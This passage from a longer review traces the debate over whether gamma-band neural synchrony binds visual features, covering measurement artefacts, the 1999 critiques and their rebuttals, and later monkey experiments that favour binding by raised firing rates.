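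Ghose and Freeman had a stronger case about where the rhythm comes from. They recorded from the part of the thalamus where Gray and Singer had found no gamma rhythm, and found rhythmic firing in 31 of 59 cells. In ten of these cells the rhythm was about ten times as strong as in the cortex, and it was stronger still when the screen showed no pattern. They proposed that much of the cortical rhythm near 50 cycles a second is spontaneous activity passed on from the retina, possibly with no function in vision. On their account, neighbouring cortical cells synchronise because they share inputs from the thalamus.

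Shared input of this kind cannot easily explain synchrony between the hemispheres, because that synchrony disappeared when surgeons cut the fibres connecting them. Ghose and Freeman accepted that connections within the cortex must produce this long-range synchrony, even if the rhythm begins elsewhere. Their results therefore weaken the claim that the cortex creates the rhythm to link features, but they do not challenge the finding that distant columns synchronise.

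In 1992, Malcolm Young, Keiji Tanaka and Shigeru Yamane reported that gamma oscillations were rare in the visual areas they examined in monkeys, whose visual system is similar to the human one. This counted against the hypothesis, because a mechanism that binds features in all ordinary vision should be common. However, whether a study detects gamma depends on the stimuli, the electrodes and the test for oscillation, and other laboratories later recorded clear gamma in monkeys.

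Recordings from awake cats showed that anaesthesia, which had also been under suspicion, did not create the gamma rhythm. In 1997 Gray and Gonzalo Viana Di Prisco recorded from the visual cortex of alert cats and again found gamma oscillations and local synchrony that depended on the stimulus. *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, a later study of cats, describes clear gamma synchrony in wakefulness and under anaesthesia. Ghose and Freeman pointed out that anaesthesia could still have hidden a role for the rhythm in attention, since their anaesthetised animals could not attend to anything.

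### Shared changes in firing rate

Even two recordings from the same awake animal can appear synchronous when they aren't. Brody showed in 1999 how the usual correction, subtracting the shuffled correlogram, can fail because of changes from trial to trial.

Suppose two cells fire independently of each other within every trial. On half the trials both fire at 10 spikes a second, and on the other half both fire at 30, perhaps because the animal is more alert. The number of coincidences is proportional to the product of the two rates. The real trials give an average product of

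(10 × 10 + 30 × 30) / 2 = 500

Shuffling mixes the quiet trials with the busy ones, so its prediction depends on the average rate of each cell:

20 × 20 = 400

With 100 one-second trials and one-millisecond bins, the raw correlogram would contain about 50 coincidences at each short lag and the shuffled one about 40. The correction would leave an excess of 25 per cent, even though neither cell's spikes influenced the timing of the other's.

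The shape of the excess can reveal the error. In this example, the excess is the same at every short lag, so it raises the whole correlogram without forming a peak. Brief responses are more misleading. If both cells fire a 20-millisecond burst that comes early on some trials and late on others, the corrected correlogram has a peak at zero lag about as wide as the burst.

Broad peaks are therefore weak evidence for synchrony. Differences in their height between two stimuli are also weak evidence, because one stimulus may make the firing rates vary more. The cat recordings in which narrow peaks recur every 20 to 25 milliseconds are much less vulnerable to this error, because slow changes in alertness cannot produce that pattern. Changes in rate fast enough to produce it would amount to a shared gamma rhythm, which is what the hypothesis requires.

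The subtraction can also miss rhythms that come from the equipment. Ghose and Freeman found cells in the thalamus that fired in time with the monitor, which refreshed 76 times a second. In some recordings this rhythm remained after the subtraction, so they did not count any cell whose rhythm matched the monitor's.

### Tiny eye movements

The second error affected the human studies. Even when people try to hold their gaze steady, their eyes make one or two tiny jumps a second, called microsaccades. The contracting eye muscles produce a brief electrical spike that reaches electrodes on the scalp and contains a wide range of gamma frequencies.

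After a picture appears, microsaccades become less frequent for a moment and then more frequent than before, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. This is when the induced gamma response usually appears. If each microsaccade adds an amount E of gamma power, and r(t) is the proportion of trials with a microsaccade at time t, the average gamma power is

P(t) = B + E · r(t)

where B is the background. If microsaccades occur at a given moment on 10 per cent of trials before the picture and on 30 per cent at 250 milliseconds, their contribution triples. The average then looks like a smooth burst of gamma activity, although no trial contains one and no neuron has changed its rhythm.

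Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues (2008) tracked people's eyes during EEG recordings and showed that microsaccades produced the transient induced gamma-band response, in *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades*. On single trials, the response began when a microsaccade did. Averaged across trials, its time course followed the rate of microsaccades. Another group replicated the artefact in *Fixational instability as a hidden source of visual brain signal*, whose experiments had 79 participants in total.

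This finding puts both of the best-known human results in doubt. Tallon-Baudry's group had found that the gamma response differed between pictures with and without a triangle at about 280 milliseconds, and Rodriguez's group had found a difference for faces at about the same time. Microsaccades vary with what people are looking at and thinking about, so they could produce both the response and its differences between pictures. Measuring phase locking doesn't rule this out, because an eye-muscle signal that reaches two electrodes can create a stable phase difference between them. The evoked response at around 100 milliseconds is less likely to come from microsaccades, but it had been the same with and without a triangle, so it didn't support binding.

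Yuval-Greenberg and Deouell (2009) called the induced response a "gamma-imposter" and urged researchers to re-evaluate earlier studies that had used it. This was difficult because laboratories had rarely recorded such small eye movements. Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues (2009), including Rodriguez and Singer, replied to the 2008 paper. The commentary *Finding Gamma* (2008) took that paper's result to raise the wider question of whether EEG can measure gamma synchrony at all.

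The artefact does not discredit gamma recordings from inside the brain. Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues themselves wrote that other methods had conclusively shown gamma oscillations in neurons. When an electrode in the cortex picks up a neuron's spikes, the signal comes from the neuron, not from an eye muscle.

Eye movements can still mislead researchers who record from awake animals, in a different way. Each microsaccade shifts the image on the retina and changes the firing of neurons throughout the visual pathway. The firing rates of two unconnected cells may rise and fall together because the eye has moved. Shuffling trials does not remove this effect, since the eye moves at different times on each trial.

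### Muscle activity

Muscles of the scalp, face and neck also produce electrical signals at gamma frequencies. To measure this contribution, Emma Whitham and colleagues (2007) recorded EEG from volunteers before and after a drug temporarily paralysed their muscles. The signal above about 20 cycles a second fell sharply during paralysis, which showed that much of what EEG had recorded in the gamma range came from muscle.

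Muscle tension lasts longer than the spike from a microsaccade, so it casts doubt on different findings, namely sustained increases in scalp gamma during tasks that require concentration. People may tense their muscles when a task is hard, which would make gamma appear to rise with mental effort. Removing trials with eye movements would not solve this problem.

Responses locked to the stimulus are less vulnerable, because muscle activity that has no fixed timing relative to the picture cancels out when researchers average the voltages. Recordings of spikes in the cortex are even less vulnerable. The two scalp artefacts therefore did not undermine the evidence for synchrony between distant columns in cats or the rivalry result, but they made the human evidence that gamma rises when people see a coherent object much weaker.

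## 1999: the case against synchrony as a code, and the replies

The measurement errors raised doubts about whether synchrony was present in some recordings, but even where it clearly was, it might have had nothing to do with binding. In September 1999 the journal *Neuron* published a set of reviews on the binding problem. In one of them, Shadlen and Movshon called the synchrony hypothesis "inadequate in conception and impoverished in support". Singer, Gray and von der Malsburg defended it in the same issue, while other contributors argued that firing rates could account for much of binding.

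### Signalling a grouping and computing it

The hypothesis describes how the brain might signal which features belong together, but not how the brain works this out. If the neurons for two contours fire together because the contours belong to one object, some process must already have established that the contours belong together.

Shadlen and Movshon illustrated the difficulty with a drawing of overlapping arrows. Two contour segments in the drawing line up and have the same colour but belong to different arrows. A rule that groups aligned contours of the same colour would wrongly join them. To avoid this, the visual system has to work out which arrow is in front and may also need to know what arrows look like.

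Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to small patches of the image, so they lack the information needed for grouping. Injuries there cause many visual problems, but none that seem specific to binding, whereas damage to the parietal lobes can cause binding errors like R.M.'s. If higher areas do the grouping, it is unclear why neurons in the primary visual cortex should synchronise. Higher areas could send the result back, but the feedback would have to reach particular columns and miss their neighbours, and the feedback fibres that anatomists had described by 1999 looked far too coarse for that. The critics also saw little point in sending back a result that the higher areas already had.

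The distinction between signalling and computing is sound, but it shows only that the hypothesis is incomplete. The brain needs to represent its groupings however it computes them. Binding by rate enhancement is incomplete in the same way, since a rise in the firing rates of one object's neurons does not explain how the brain selected those neurons.

Von der Malsburg and Schneider's 1986 model also gave supporters part of an answer. In the model, the same interactions synchronise the cells and sort them into groups, so signalling and computing are one process. The weakness is the grouping rule. Von der Malsburg and Singer had expected long-range fibres to link columns that prefer the same angle, which would favour aligned contours, and the arrows show how that rule can fail. The argument about feedback is weaker because it depended on what anatomists knew at the time.

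### What reads the signal

Synchrony can bind features only if something in the brain responds to it. A later neuron could act as a coincidence detector, firing only when a particular set of its inputs fires together. But that neuron would then represent one combination of features, which makes it what neuroscientists call a cardinal neuron. The hypothesis was meant to avoid needing a cardinal neuron for every combination, and synchrony doesn't reduce the number of neurons needed if each combination requires its own coincidence detector.

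Synchrony might instead be detected by a population of neurons, each responding to coincidences among many possible groups of inputs. Shadlen and Movshon replied that these neurons would signal with their firing rates, so their output would carry no tag and the binding problem would recur at the next stage. This reply assumes that the timing is lost. A neuron that fires just after its inputs coincide also signals when they did, so a chain of such neurons could preserve the tag. Whether cortical neurons are precise enough to do this is an empirical question.

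The problem of the reader applies to any proposed neural code. DeCharms and Zador began *Neural Representation And The Cortical Code* (2000) by asking how to tell whether a neural signal is part of the representation of a perceptual experience. An experimenter with two electrodes and a computer can detect synchrony that no neuron responds to. Researchers could not directly test how synchrony affects downstream neurons until they could control spikes with light, years after this exchange.

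Von der Malsburg replied that cardinal neurons are not sufficient on their own either. In *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), he wrote that the standard picture of neural networks is well supported by data but may be incomplete. The problem arises when two objects appear at once. Brette calls this the superposition catastrophe in *Rate vs. timing (XII) Flavors of spike-based theories (2) Binding by synchrony*.

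The square-and-triangle example in von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* shows why a cardinal neuron does not escape the binding problem. A neuron for a triangle at the top of the display might take input from cells for triangles anywhere and from cells for any shape at the top. It would also fire when a square is at the top and a triangle is at the bottom. It could avoid this mistake by responding only to synchronous spikes, like the neuron that picks out a red circle by the timing of its inputs. Synchrony could therefore make cardinal neurons more reliable even if it did not reduce the number the brain needs.

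In *Neuronal assemblies*, Singer, Engel and colleagues also accepted a role for both individual neurons and assemblies. They proposed that individual neurons represent simple relations between features, while assemblies represent complex relations that would otherwise need too many specialised neurons. The brain then doesn't need a neuron for every object, but it would still have no dedicated reader for an unfamiliar object's assembly.

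One possible reply came from the neglected half of von der Malsburg's theory, which proposed that connections between synchronous cells strengthen within a fraction of a second. A neuron could then learn to detect a new combination of features while the object was still in view. The critics' argument works well if the brain's connections are fixed, but it is weaker if they can change that quickly, which nobody had shown in the visual cortex by 1999.

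### How often spikes coincide by chance

A reader must also distinguish meaningful coincidences from accidental ones. Shadlen and Movshon started with a case in which it can. Ten neurons each fire 10 times a second, independently and at random, and all send their spikes to one reader. The reader receives 100 spikes a second. In the 5 milliseconds after any one spike, it should therefore receive 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 more on average. For random spikes with that average, the chance of three or more is

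P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.5) · (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

A reader that fires when four spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds would thus fire by chance after about 1.4 per cent of incoming spikes, or a little more than once a second. That is rare enough for its spikes to be informative. The same formula gives the rates for stricter and looser readers.

| Spikes needed within 5 ms | Chance after any one spike | Accidental coincidences per second |
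|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.090 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Even here, the reader neuron's firing reveals little about which features go together, because there are 210 ways to choose four inputs from ten. Other readers with overlapping inputs could narrow this down. Requiring five or more inputs would make accidental firing very rare, but the critics thought this conceded their point, because a neuron that fires when half of ten chosen inputs are active is already close to a cardinal neuron.

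Real cortical neurons have many more inputs. Each receives 3,000 to 10,000 synapses, about 85 per cent of them excitatory. From the density of neurons and the chance that two neighbours connect, Shadlen and Movshon estimated that about 1,000 neurons within 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres directly excite any given cell. If each fires 10 times a second, the cell receives 10,000 spikes a second, or an average of 50 every 5 milliseconds. The chance of fewer than three arriving in that time is less than one in a trillion. Every spike arrives together with dozens of others, so a neuron that fired whenever four spikes coincided would fire constantly.

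The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only a receiving neuron with a low threshold. Suppose the neuron instead fires when it receives 80 spikes within 5 milliseconds. Random inputs that average 50 spikes per window have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7, so 80 is more than four standard deviations above the average. With 200 separate windows per second, chance alone would produce 80 spikes only about once every 90 seconds. A group of synchronised neurons that added 30 spikes to one window would therefore be easy to distinguish from chance.

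That rescue depends on the other inputs being independent, which is unlikely when neighbouring neurons share many of their own inputs. If the spike counts of each pair have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is

√(50 × (1 + 999 × 0.01)) ≈ 23

An extra 30 spikes is then an ordinary fluctuation. Changes in firing rate also cause trouble. If a stronger stimulus raises every input from 10 to 16 spikes a second, the reader receives 80 spikes in an average window without any synchrony. A reader with a fixed threshold would respond to a bright object as if it were bound, although inhibition that rises with excitation could offset this.

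The width of the time window also matters. Shadlen and Movshon report that von der Malsburg suggested in 1981 that binding spikes would have to fall within about 3 milliseconds of each other. Van der Velde and de Kamps note that Gray, Singer and von der Malsburg all assumed a limit of 10 milliseconds in 1999. A receiving neuron with 1,000 inputs would receive an average of 30 spikes by chance in the narrower window and 100 in the wider one. Experimenters typically reported synchrony within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and some counted correlogram peaks at least 50 milliseconds wide. The critics conceded that a code precise to a millisecond would be more plausible, but they knew of no evidence that cortical neurons could detect timing that precise. They also pointed out that a sudden visual event produces bursts of spikes at least as well aligned as the reported synchrony, so a receiving neuron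 could respond to them as if they signaled binding.

### Can a cortical neuron detect coincidences?

Shadlen had already argued about this with the modeller William Softky. Softky proposed that a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, amplify spikes that arrive together while strong inhibition cancels the rest. The neuron would then respond only to very recent coincidences.

In *Is there a signal in the noise?*, Shadlen and Newsome (1995) argued for a noisier neuron. Their model has 300 excitatory and 150 inhibitory inputs, each firing about 100 times a second. An excitatory spike raises the voltage by one step, which is a twenty-fifth of the distance from rest to threshold, and an inhibitory spike lowers it by two steps. About 30 excitatory and 15 inhibitory spikes arrive each millisecond, so their effects cancel on average. The voltage wanders at random and occasionally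 crosses the threshold.

They then took the exact inputs from the two milliseconds before one of the model neuron's spikes and replayed them among new inputs. If the neuron were detecting coincidences, the same pattern should usually make it fire again. In repeated simulations, the pattern failed to do so 70 to 80 per cent of the time, because the outcome also depended on the neuron's voltage when the pattern arrived.

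This shows that little can be inferred from one spike of such a neuron about the exact inputs that preceded it. The result is weaker evidence about synchrony, because the replayed patterns were ordinary stretches of random input. In the model, 25 extra excitatory spikes arriving at once would carry the voltage from rest to threshold, and a twelfth of the excitatory inputs could supply them. Shadlen and Newsome accepted that an overwhelming burst of excitation would reliably produce a precisely timed spike. They also granted that Softky's neuron could transmit a coincidence code, although they found it fanciful given the data.

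Dendrites could in principle restore the favourable case of ten inputs, because a neuron with 1,000 inputs spread evenly across 100 branches has ten on each, and each branch could detect coincidences separately. But if each branch responded to four spikes in 5 milliseconds, the whole neuron would register about 140 accidental coincidences a second. The branches would need a stricter rule, and the inputs for one object would have to connect to the same branch.

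In 2000 Rony Azouz and Charles Gray reported a mechanism for detecting coincidences in the cortical neurons of living animals. A cell fired at a lower voltage when its voltage had risen quickly, as it does when many inputs arrive together. This weakened the claim that cortical neurons lack the machinery to detect coincidences, but neurons can respond to coincidences without those coincidences signaling binding.

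### A second look at the recordings

Shadlen and Movshon also thought the evidence from recordings was weaker than its reputation suggested. The 1989 experiment with one long bar or two short ones had done more than any other to promote the hypothesis, but its main comparison was reported for only two cases out of a much larger number of recordings. Earlier work had found that correlation falls with distance across the cortex, so a bar that filled the gap between two sites might be expected to raise the correlation. Grouping also often joins contours that differ in angle, but the Frankfurt group had found weak synchrony or none for such contours.

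In the rivalry experiment on squinting cats, Fries and colleagues used eye movements to establish which eye dominated, but they did so in separate sessions from the neural recordings and under different visual conditions. The link between synchrony and what the cats perceived at the time was therefore an inference, which the critics called an "intriguing conjecture".

Laboratories also disagreed about how common the rhythm was. Singer's group and a few others found it in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories found it at 2 to 5 per cent of sites. Singer's group had reported that neurons more than about 2 millimetres apart rarely synchronised without a rhythm, so if the rhythm is rare, long-range synchrony must be rare too. Even if the rhythm is common, each cycle has room for only two separate objects at a precision of 10 milliseconds. That limit is less damaging than it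 looks, since people may bind only a few objects at once. The rarity of the rhythm is the more serious problem, unless differences in method explain it.

### Binding with firing rates

Other contributors to the issue questioned whether binding needs a timing code. Reynolds and Desimone proposed that attention solves part of the problem. They had recorded from neurons in areas V2 and V4 of monkeys while two stimuli were in the same receptive field, one that evoked a strong response from the neuron and one that evoked a weak response. When the monkey attended elsewhere, the response to the pair fell between the responses to each stimulus alone. When it attended to one of the two, the neuron responded almost as if the other were absent.

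Attention could link features represented by different neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to vertical bars of any colour and another to dark bars at any angle. A dark horizontal bar and a light vertical bar shown together would activate both neurons, which could wrongly suggest a dark vertical bar. If the animal attends to the dark bar, the "dark" neuron stays active and the "vertical" neuron quietens, so both responses now match that bar.

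The evidence for this mechanism was stronger than the evidence for synchrony in one respect, because the experimenters had controlled what the animals attended to. But Reynolds and Desimone presented attention as a partial solution. Attention deals with one object at a time, and the brain still has to find an object's edges before it can attend to the whole object.

Singer doubted that a rise in firing rate could mark features as related. *Oscillations, Synchrony, and Neuronal Codes* explains that a neuron's rate also depends on how strong the stimulus is and how well it suits the neuron, so two strong responses may be to unrelated features. The attention experiments give this objection some support. Reynolds and Desimone report that V4 neurons responded to an attended stimulus as if its contrast were about 22 per cent higher. One neuron's rate alone would therefore not give a later neuron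 enough information to distinguish attention from an increase in contrast. Singer later revised his account of synchrony, but this ambiguity remains a problem for any code that uses rate both to represent a stimulus and to mark features as related.

Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio took a different approach in *Are Cortical Models Really Bound by the "Binding Problem"?* (1999), drawing on a model of object recognition they had built. In the model, neurons at successive stages respond to increasingly complex features, and at some stages a neuron takes only its strongest input. Suppose three cells detect the same shape in three places. An image that contains the shape might produce responses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, while clutter produces 0.4 in each. A neuron that adds its inputs gets 1.1 for the shape and 1.2 for the clutter, so it responds more strongly to the clutter. A neuron that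 takes the maximum gets 0.9 for the shape and 0.4 for the clutter, so it responds more strongly to the shape.

The model is evidence against the claim that recognising an object among others requires a special binding signal. It is less useful for explaining how the brain handles an unfamiliar object or decides which of several crossing contours belong together. In their review, Geoffrey Ghose and John Maunsell raised the related question of what role is left for binding if the visual cortex has specialised neurons.

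Shadlen and Movshon suggested that the brain completes binding in the parietal cortex, as part of planning actions. To lift a teacup by its handle, a person must know which handle belongs to which cup. Some parietal neurons respond to a target when an instruction elsewhere in the visual field marks it as the place to look next, so their firing rates already link the instruction to the target. The brain would need only the groupings that matter for actions it might take, which limits the number of combinations. Shadlen and Movshon admitted that this was a skeleton of a theory and that they had not specified how the computation works, a gap much like the one in the synchrony hypothesis they rejected.

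### The experiment the critics proposed

Shadlen and Movshon called the theory "untenable", but they acknowledged that nobody had yet done the right experiment, and they designed one. In their design, a monkey looks at a central spot while several overlapping arrows appear. One end of an arrow briefly changes colour, and after a delay the monkey must look at that arrow's other end. It can do this reliably only if it has worked out which parts belong to the same arrow.

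Meanwhile, electrodes record from two neurons with separate receptive fields, which fall on the same arrow in some trials and on different arrows in others. Binding by synchrony predicts more synchrony when both fields are on the same arrow. It also predicts that synchrony will differ between correct and mistaken choices when the picture is identical. Experimenters could vary whether the contours line up and whether another arrow covers part of them. This would separate the effect of belonging to one object from the effect of being aligned, which the recordings with bars had not done.

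## 1996 to 2015: recordings that set synchrony against perceived grouping

Between 1996 and 2015, several laboratories ran experiments, mostly in monkeys, much like the one Shadlen and Movshon had asked for. They changed which features belonged together and checked whether synchrony changed to match. The results were mixed, but synchrony tended to matter less in experiments that controlled the stimulus better. Much of the evidence for the rival hypothesis, binding by rate enhancement, also comes from this period.

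### What makes a recording a test of binding

The stimulus in a neuron's receptive field strongly affects the neuron's firing and can affect its synchrony with other neurons. A good test therefore keeps the stimulus in two neurons' receptive fields the same and changes something elsewhere that determines whether the two features belong to one object. The 1989 comparison between a long bar and two short bars moving together nearly did this, but the long bar also filled the gap between the fields.

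The animal's behavior should also show what it sees. Experimenters can often guess how a monkey sees a picture from how people see it, but this is risky when people can see the picture in two ways. It is safer to use a task that the monkey can do only if it groups the features correctly.

The test is more informative still if the rival hypothesis predicts a different result. Suppose a monkey attends to one of two curves. Neurons 1 and 2 have receptive fields on that curve, and neuron 3 has its field on the other. Binding by synchrony predicts that neurons 1 and 2 fire together more often than neurons 1 and 3, even if all three have the same firing rate. Binding by rate enhancement predicts that neurons 1 and 2 fire faster than they would if the monkey ignored their curve, whether or not they synchronize. If both effects appear, the recording alone cannot show which one the brain uses.

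### Moving bars and overlapping gratings

Kreiter and Singer (1996), in *Stimulus-Dependent Synchronization of Neuronal Responses in the Visual Cortex*, recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to motion, in awake macaque monkeys. They chose pairs of cells at separate sites with overlapping receptive fields but different preferred directions. When a single moving bar activated both cells, the cells could fire in synchrony. When two bars appeared, each moving in the direction that one of the cells preferred, the cells showed much less synchrony or none.

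This result, from awake monkeys, is what binding by synchrony predicts. But one bar and two bars are different stimuli inside the receptive fields, so the change in synchrony may not reflect the number of objects the monkey saw.

Plaids reduce this problem. A plaid is two overlapping striped patterns, called gratings, that drift in different directions. Depending on the brightness of the places where the stripes cross, people see either one surface moving in an intermediate direction or two surfaces sliding over each other. Experimenters can therefore change the grouping without changing the angle or motion of the stripes.

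In 2000 Miguel Castelo-Branco, Singer and their colleagues showed plaids to anaesthetised cats and recorded from area 18 and a motion area in the suprasylvian cortex. *Synchronization Dynamics in Response to Plaid Stimuli in Monkey V1* (Lima, Singer and colleagues, 2009) summarises the results. Cells that preferred the same direction, and whose receptive fields overlapped or lay in line, synchronised whether the plaid would look to a person like one surface or two. This fits the hypothesis, because both cells were responding to the same grating. Cells whose preferred directions differed by more than 20 degrees, and whose fields did not line up, synchronised only when the plaid would look like one surface.

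The pairs with different preferences gave the hypothesis some of its best support, because their synchrony changed with the expected grouping while the stripes stayed the same. But the cats were anaesthetised and could not report what they saw. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner addressed this in 2003 by training a monkey to report whether a plaid moved as one surface. According to Lima and colleagues, the synchrony of cells in MT had no consistent relation to whether the plaid moved coherently.

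Lima and colleagues then looked for the effect in the primary visual cortex (V1) of four awake monkeys. In their main task, a monkey watched a central spot and released a lever when it changed colour. Meanwhile, a single grating appeared and a second joined it partway through the trial, or both appeared first and one later disappeared. The brighter grating stayed in front and did not change.

A single grating produced a strong, steady gamma rhythm of 30 to 65 cycles a second. Adding a second grating to form a plaid greatly reduced the rhythm in the spikes and raised its frequency in the local field potential by about 10 per cent. Changes in firing rate did not explain the reduction, and the effect did not depend on whether the plaid was likely to look like one surface or two. One monkey also learned to watch for a change in the brightness of one grating while ignoring the other, but the synchrony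 still did not follow the grouping.

The monkeys never reported how the plaids looked, so on that point the experiment is weaker than Thiele and Stoner's. But it shows that adding a second grating can disrupt gamma whether or not the two gratings look like one surface. Lima and colleagues suggested that cells with similar preferences reinforce one another's rhythm when they all respond to one grating, and that two gratings make different groups of cells compete. The team, which included Singer, the hypothesis's best-known defender, concluded that V1 is unlikely to bind the features needed to segment a scene and that higher areas probably do.

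In *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?*, Palanca and DeAngelis (2005) returned to MT. They noted that earlier studies had concentrated on cells whose receptive fields overlapped or lay in line, and they sampled a wider range of pairs. They also controlled the stimulus differently, by showing partly hidden objects. Covering the parts near the receptive fields removes local differences between displays, while the visible parts farther away still indicate which features belong together.

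Spike synchrony barely depended on grouping. Gamma synchrony between field potentials could be significantly stronger when the features belonged together, but the difference was small compared with the variation between pairs of sites, so a downstream neuron would have had trouble using it. The effect also shrank when the experimenters hid the stimulus differences near the receptive fields, which suggests that some of the apparent effect of grouping came from the local stimulus.

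### Textures and curves

Other tests in V1 used stationary objects. In *Neuronal synchrony does not represent texture segregation* (1998), Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse showed monkeys a textured figure on a textured background. For example, a patch of slanted lines stands out as a square when the lines around it slant the other way. If synchrony marks the square as one object, two sites with receptive fields inside it should be more synchronous than two sites with receptive fields on opposite sides of its edge. They most often found equal synchrony in the two cases.

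Researchers in Marburg reached a different conclusion in 2000. Two monkeys viewed a grating in which a square was visible only because its stripes were shifted relative to the rest. The researchers measured gamma coherence, which is how consistently the gamma rhythms in the field potentials at two sites kept in step. Coherence was much lower when an edge of the square separated the sites than when the grating had no square. The drop came late in the response and was clear only in the field potentials. The result leaves open the possibility that gamma helps separate a figure from its background, but field potentials do not show whether individual neurons were sending later cells a usable timing signal.

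*Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (2004), by Pieter Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse, reported the test of synchrony closest to the one the critics had proposed. Roelfsema had helped run the 1997 rivalry experiment that supported synchrony. In the 2004 experiment, a monkey looked at a small spot from which one curve led to a red circle. A second curve led elsewhere. The monkey had to follow the connected curve mentally and then move its eyes to the circle at its end. To find the right circle reliably, it had to work out which pieces of contour belonged to that curve.

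Electrodes in V1 recorded from neurons with receptive fields at different points on the two curves. Roelfsema later wrote that the results showed no gamma synchrony. The peaks in the cross-correlograms were about 100 milliseconds wide, or three to eight gamma cycles, which is too wide to separate two objects within one cycle. The correlation coefficients were around 0.01.

Such a small number is not enough to dismiss the synchrony, because in the earlier calculation with 1,000 inputs, correlations of 0.01 between pairs roughly tripled the fluctuations in their total. The stronger evidence against binding is that the correlation was about the same whether two receptive fields lay on the same curve or on different curves. The experimenters could also design displays in which grouping reduced synchrony. In one of the three monkeys, the neurons did not synchronise at all.

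Some researchers had suggested that slower alpha rhythms, 8 to 12 cycles a second, might bind features too far apart for gamma. The wide peaks in the curve experiment were closer to that range, but they did not follow the grouping either. Roelfsema adds that some people have no clear alpha rhythm in their EEG, yet are unlikely to have binding problems, because such problems come with severe symptoms.

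The experiment tested only V1 and one kind of grouping, so it could not rule out synchrony elsewhere in the brain. But it showed that monkeys can group contours without a matching pattern of synchrony in V1, where much of the original evidence came from.

### Binding by raising firing rates

In the curve-tracing task, firing rates distinguished the two curves, but synchrony did not. V1 neurons respond similarly to both curves at first. Then neurons whose receptive fields lie on the curve the monkey is tracing fire faster than those on the other curve.

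The increase takes time to travel along the curve. In one set of recordings that Roelfsema reproduces, it appeared about 113 milliseconds after the picture for contours near the start of the curve and about 240 milliseconds after the picture for contours near the end. People also take longer to trace longer curves. Roelfsema interprets this as attention spreading from one piece of contour to the next until it covers the whole object.

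Binding by rate enhancement extends this idea to every kind of feature, including features that different areas represent. Researchers have found higher firing rates for attended objects in most cortical areas they have examined and in the thalamus. In V1 the increase spreads to contours that share a colour, touch one another or continue in the same direction, in line with the Gestalt rules. When a textured figure stands out from its background, the rate is higher throughout the figure and drops just outside its edge.

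Limited evidence also comes from a human brain. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* (2016) reports recordings from two electrodes in area V2 or V3 of a patient with epilepsy. The neurons fired faster when the patient mentally traced a curve through their receptive fields, and also for regions that stood out from the background. The field potential had a strong gamma rhythm, so the rate effects were not limited to cortex without gamma.

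Curve tracing does not separate grouping from attention, as von der Heydt (2015) points out in *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*. The monkey has to attend to the curve, so the higher firing rates might show only what it is attending to. The best reply is that attention also spreads when the task does not require it. When a monkey attends to one bar in an array, the increase in firing spreads to other bars in line with it. This suggests that the increase follows the grouping, but some other process might still determine the grouping first. Showing that grouping depends on the late activity required an intervention, which a later experiment provided by silencing V1 in mice.

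Higher firing rates can mark only one group at a time, whereas spike timing could distinguish several at once. The brain could in theory mark different groups with different increases in firing rate, but Roelfsema finds it hard to see how later areas could pick out the group with the second-highest rate. He therefore proposes that features are either in the attended group or outside it.

People's behaviour is consistent with this limit. Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema gave participants several curves to trace and found that participants grouped the parts of only one curve at a time. In another experiment, people judged whether two marks in a line drawing lay on the same object. They took longer when the marks were farther apart or the path between them ran through narrow parts of the object. A model in which grouping spreads outwards, faster through wide regions, predicted the differences in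 reaction time with a correlation of 0.76.

These results fit binding by rate enhancement better than they fit a process that tags every object at once. They do not rule out synchrony, because the brain might tag several objects in parallel and still need attention to compare or report them one by one.

Supporters of synchrony have objected to explaining grouping by firing rates. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (2021) argues that coincident spikes reduce confusion between groups, allow faster detection of related neurons, and identify a group even when firing rates fluctuate. The speed advantage is less persuasive for curve tracing, where longer curves take longer to group, but the point about fluctuating rates is harder to answer.

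Roelfsema partly answers Singer's objection that contrast also changes firing rates. Attention strongly affects some V1 neurons and hardly affects others, so the brain could compare the two kinds. Suppose both kinds fire 20 times a second for a faint contour and 40 times for a bright one, and attention raises the rate of only one kind, by 30 per cent. That kind would then fire 26 times a second for the faint contour and 52 for the bright one, which is 1.3 times the rate of the other kind in both cases.

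| Contour | Neuron unaffected by attention | Neuron affected by attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, ignored | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Faint, attended | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Bright, ignored | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Bright, attended | 40 | 52 | 1.3 |

The affected neuron fires more for the bright, ignored contour than for the faint, attended one, but the ratio identifies the attended contour in both cases. Although real neurons are noisier than in this example, experimenters have decoded contrast and attention separately from the same population in V1. This does not show that other neurons make the same comparison, just as critics of synchrony had questioned whether other neurons use coincident spikes.

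The 2004 curve experiment also supported the rate hypothesis through correlations in firing rate. The firing rates of V1 neurons tended to rise and fall together from trial to trial, most strongly when the neurons responded to the same object. Fluctuations in attention explained most of this correlation. Such slow, shared changes in rate can produce false signs of synchrony, as Brody had warned, but in this experiment they were related to grouping.

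### Synchrony between the edges of one object

In 2015 Anne Martin and Rüdiger von der Heydt found synchrony that did depend on whether two edges belonged to the same object. Their experiment involved border ownership, a property of many neurons in early visual areas, especially V2. An edge between a figure and its background belongs to the figure, and these neurons respond more strongly to an edge when the figure is on one particular side of it, even though their small receptive fields contain only the edge.

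To explain border ownership, von der Heydt's group had proposed that a higher area contains "grouping cells". Each would collect signals from neurons that respond to edges arranged roughly in a ring, as an object's edges often are, and send feedback that raises those neurons' firing rates. This route would help explain why border ownership appears so quickly, just 10 to 35 milliseconds after a neuron starts to respond. Signals crossing V1 or V2 along the slow fibres within the cortex would need about 100 milliseconds.

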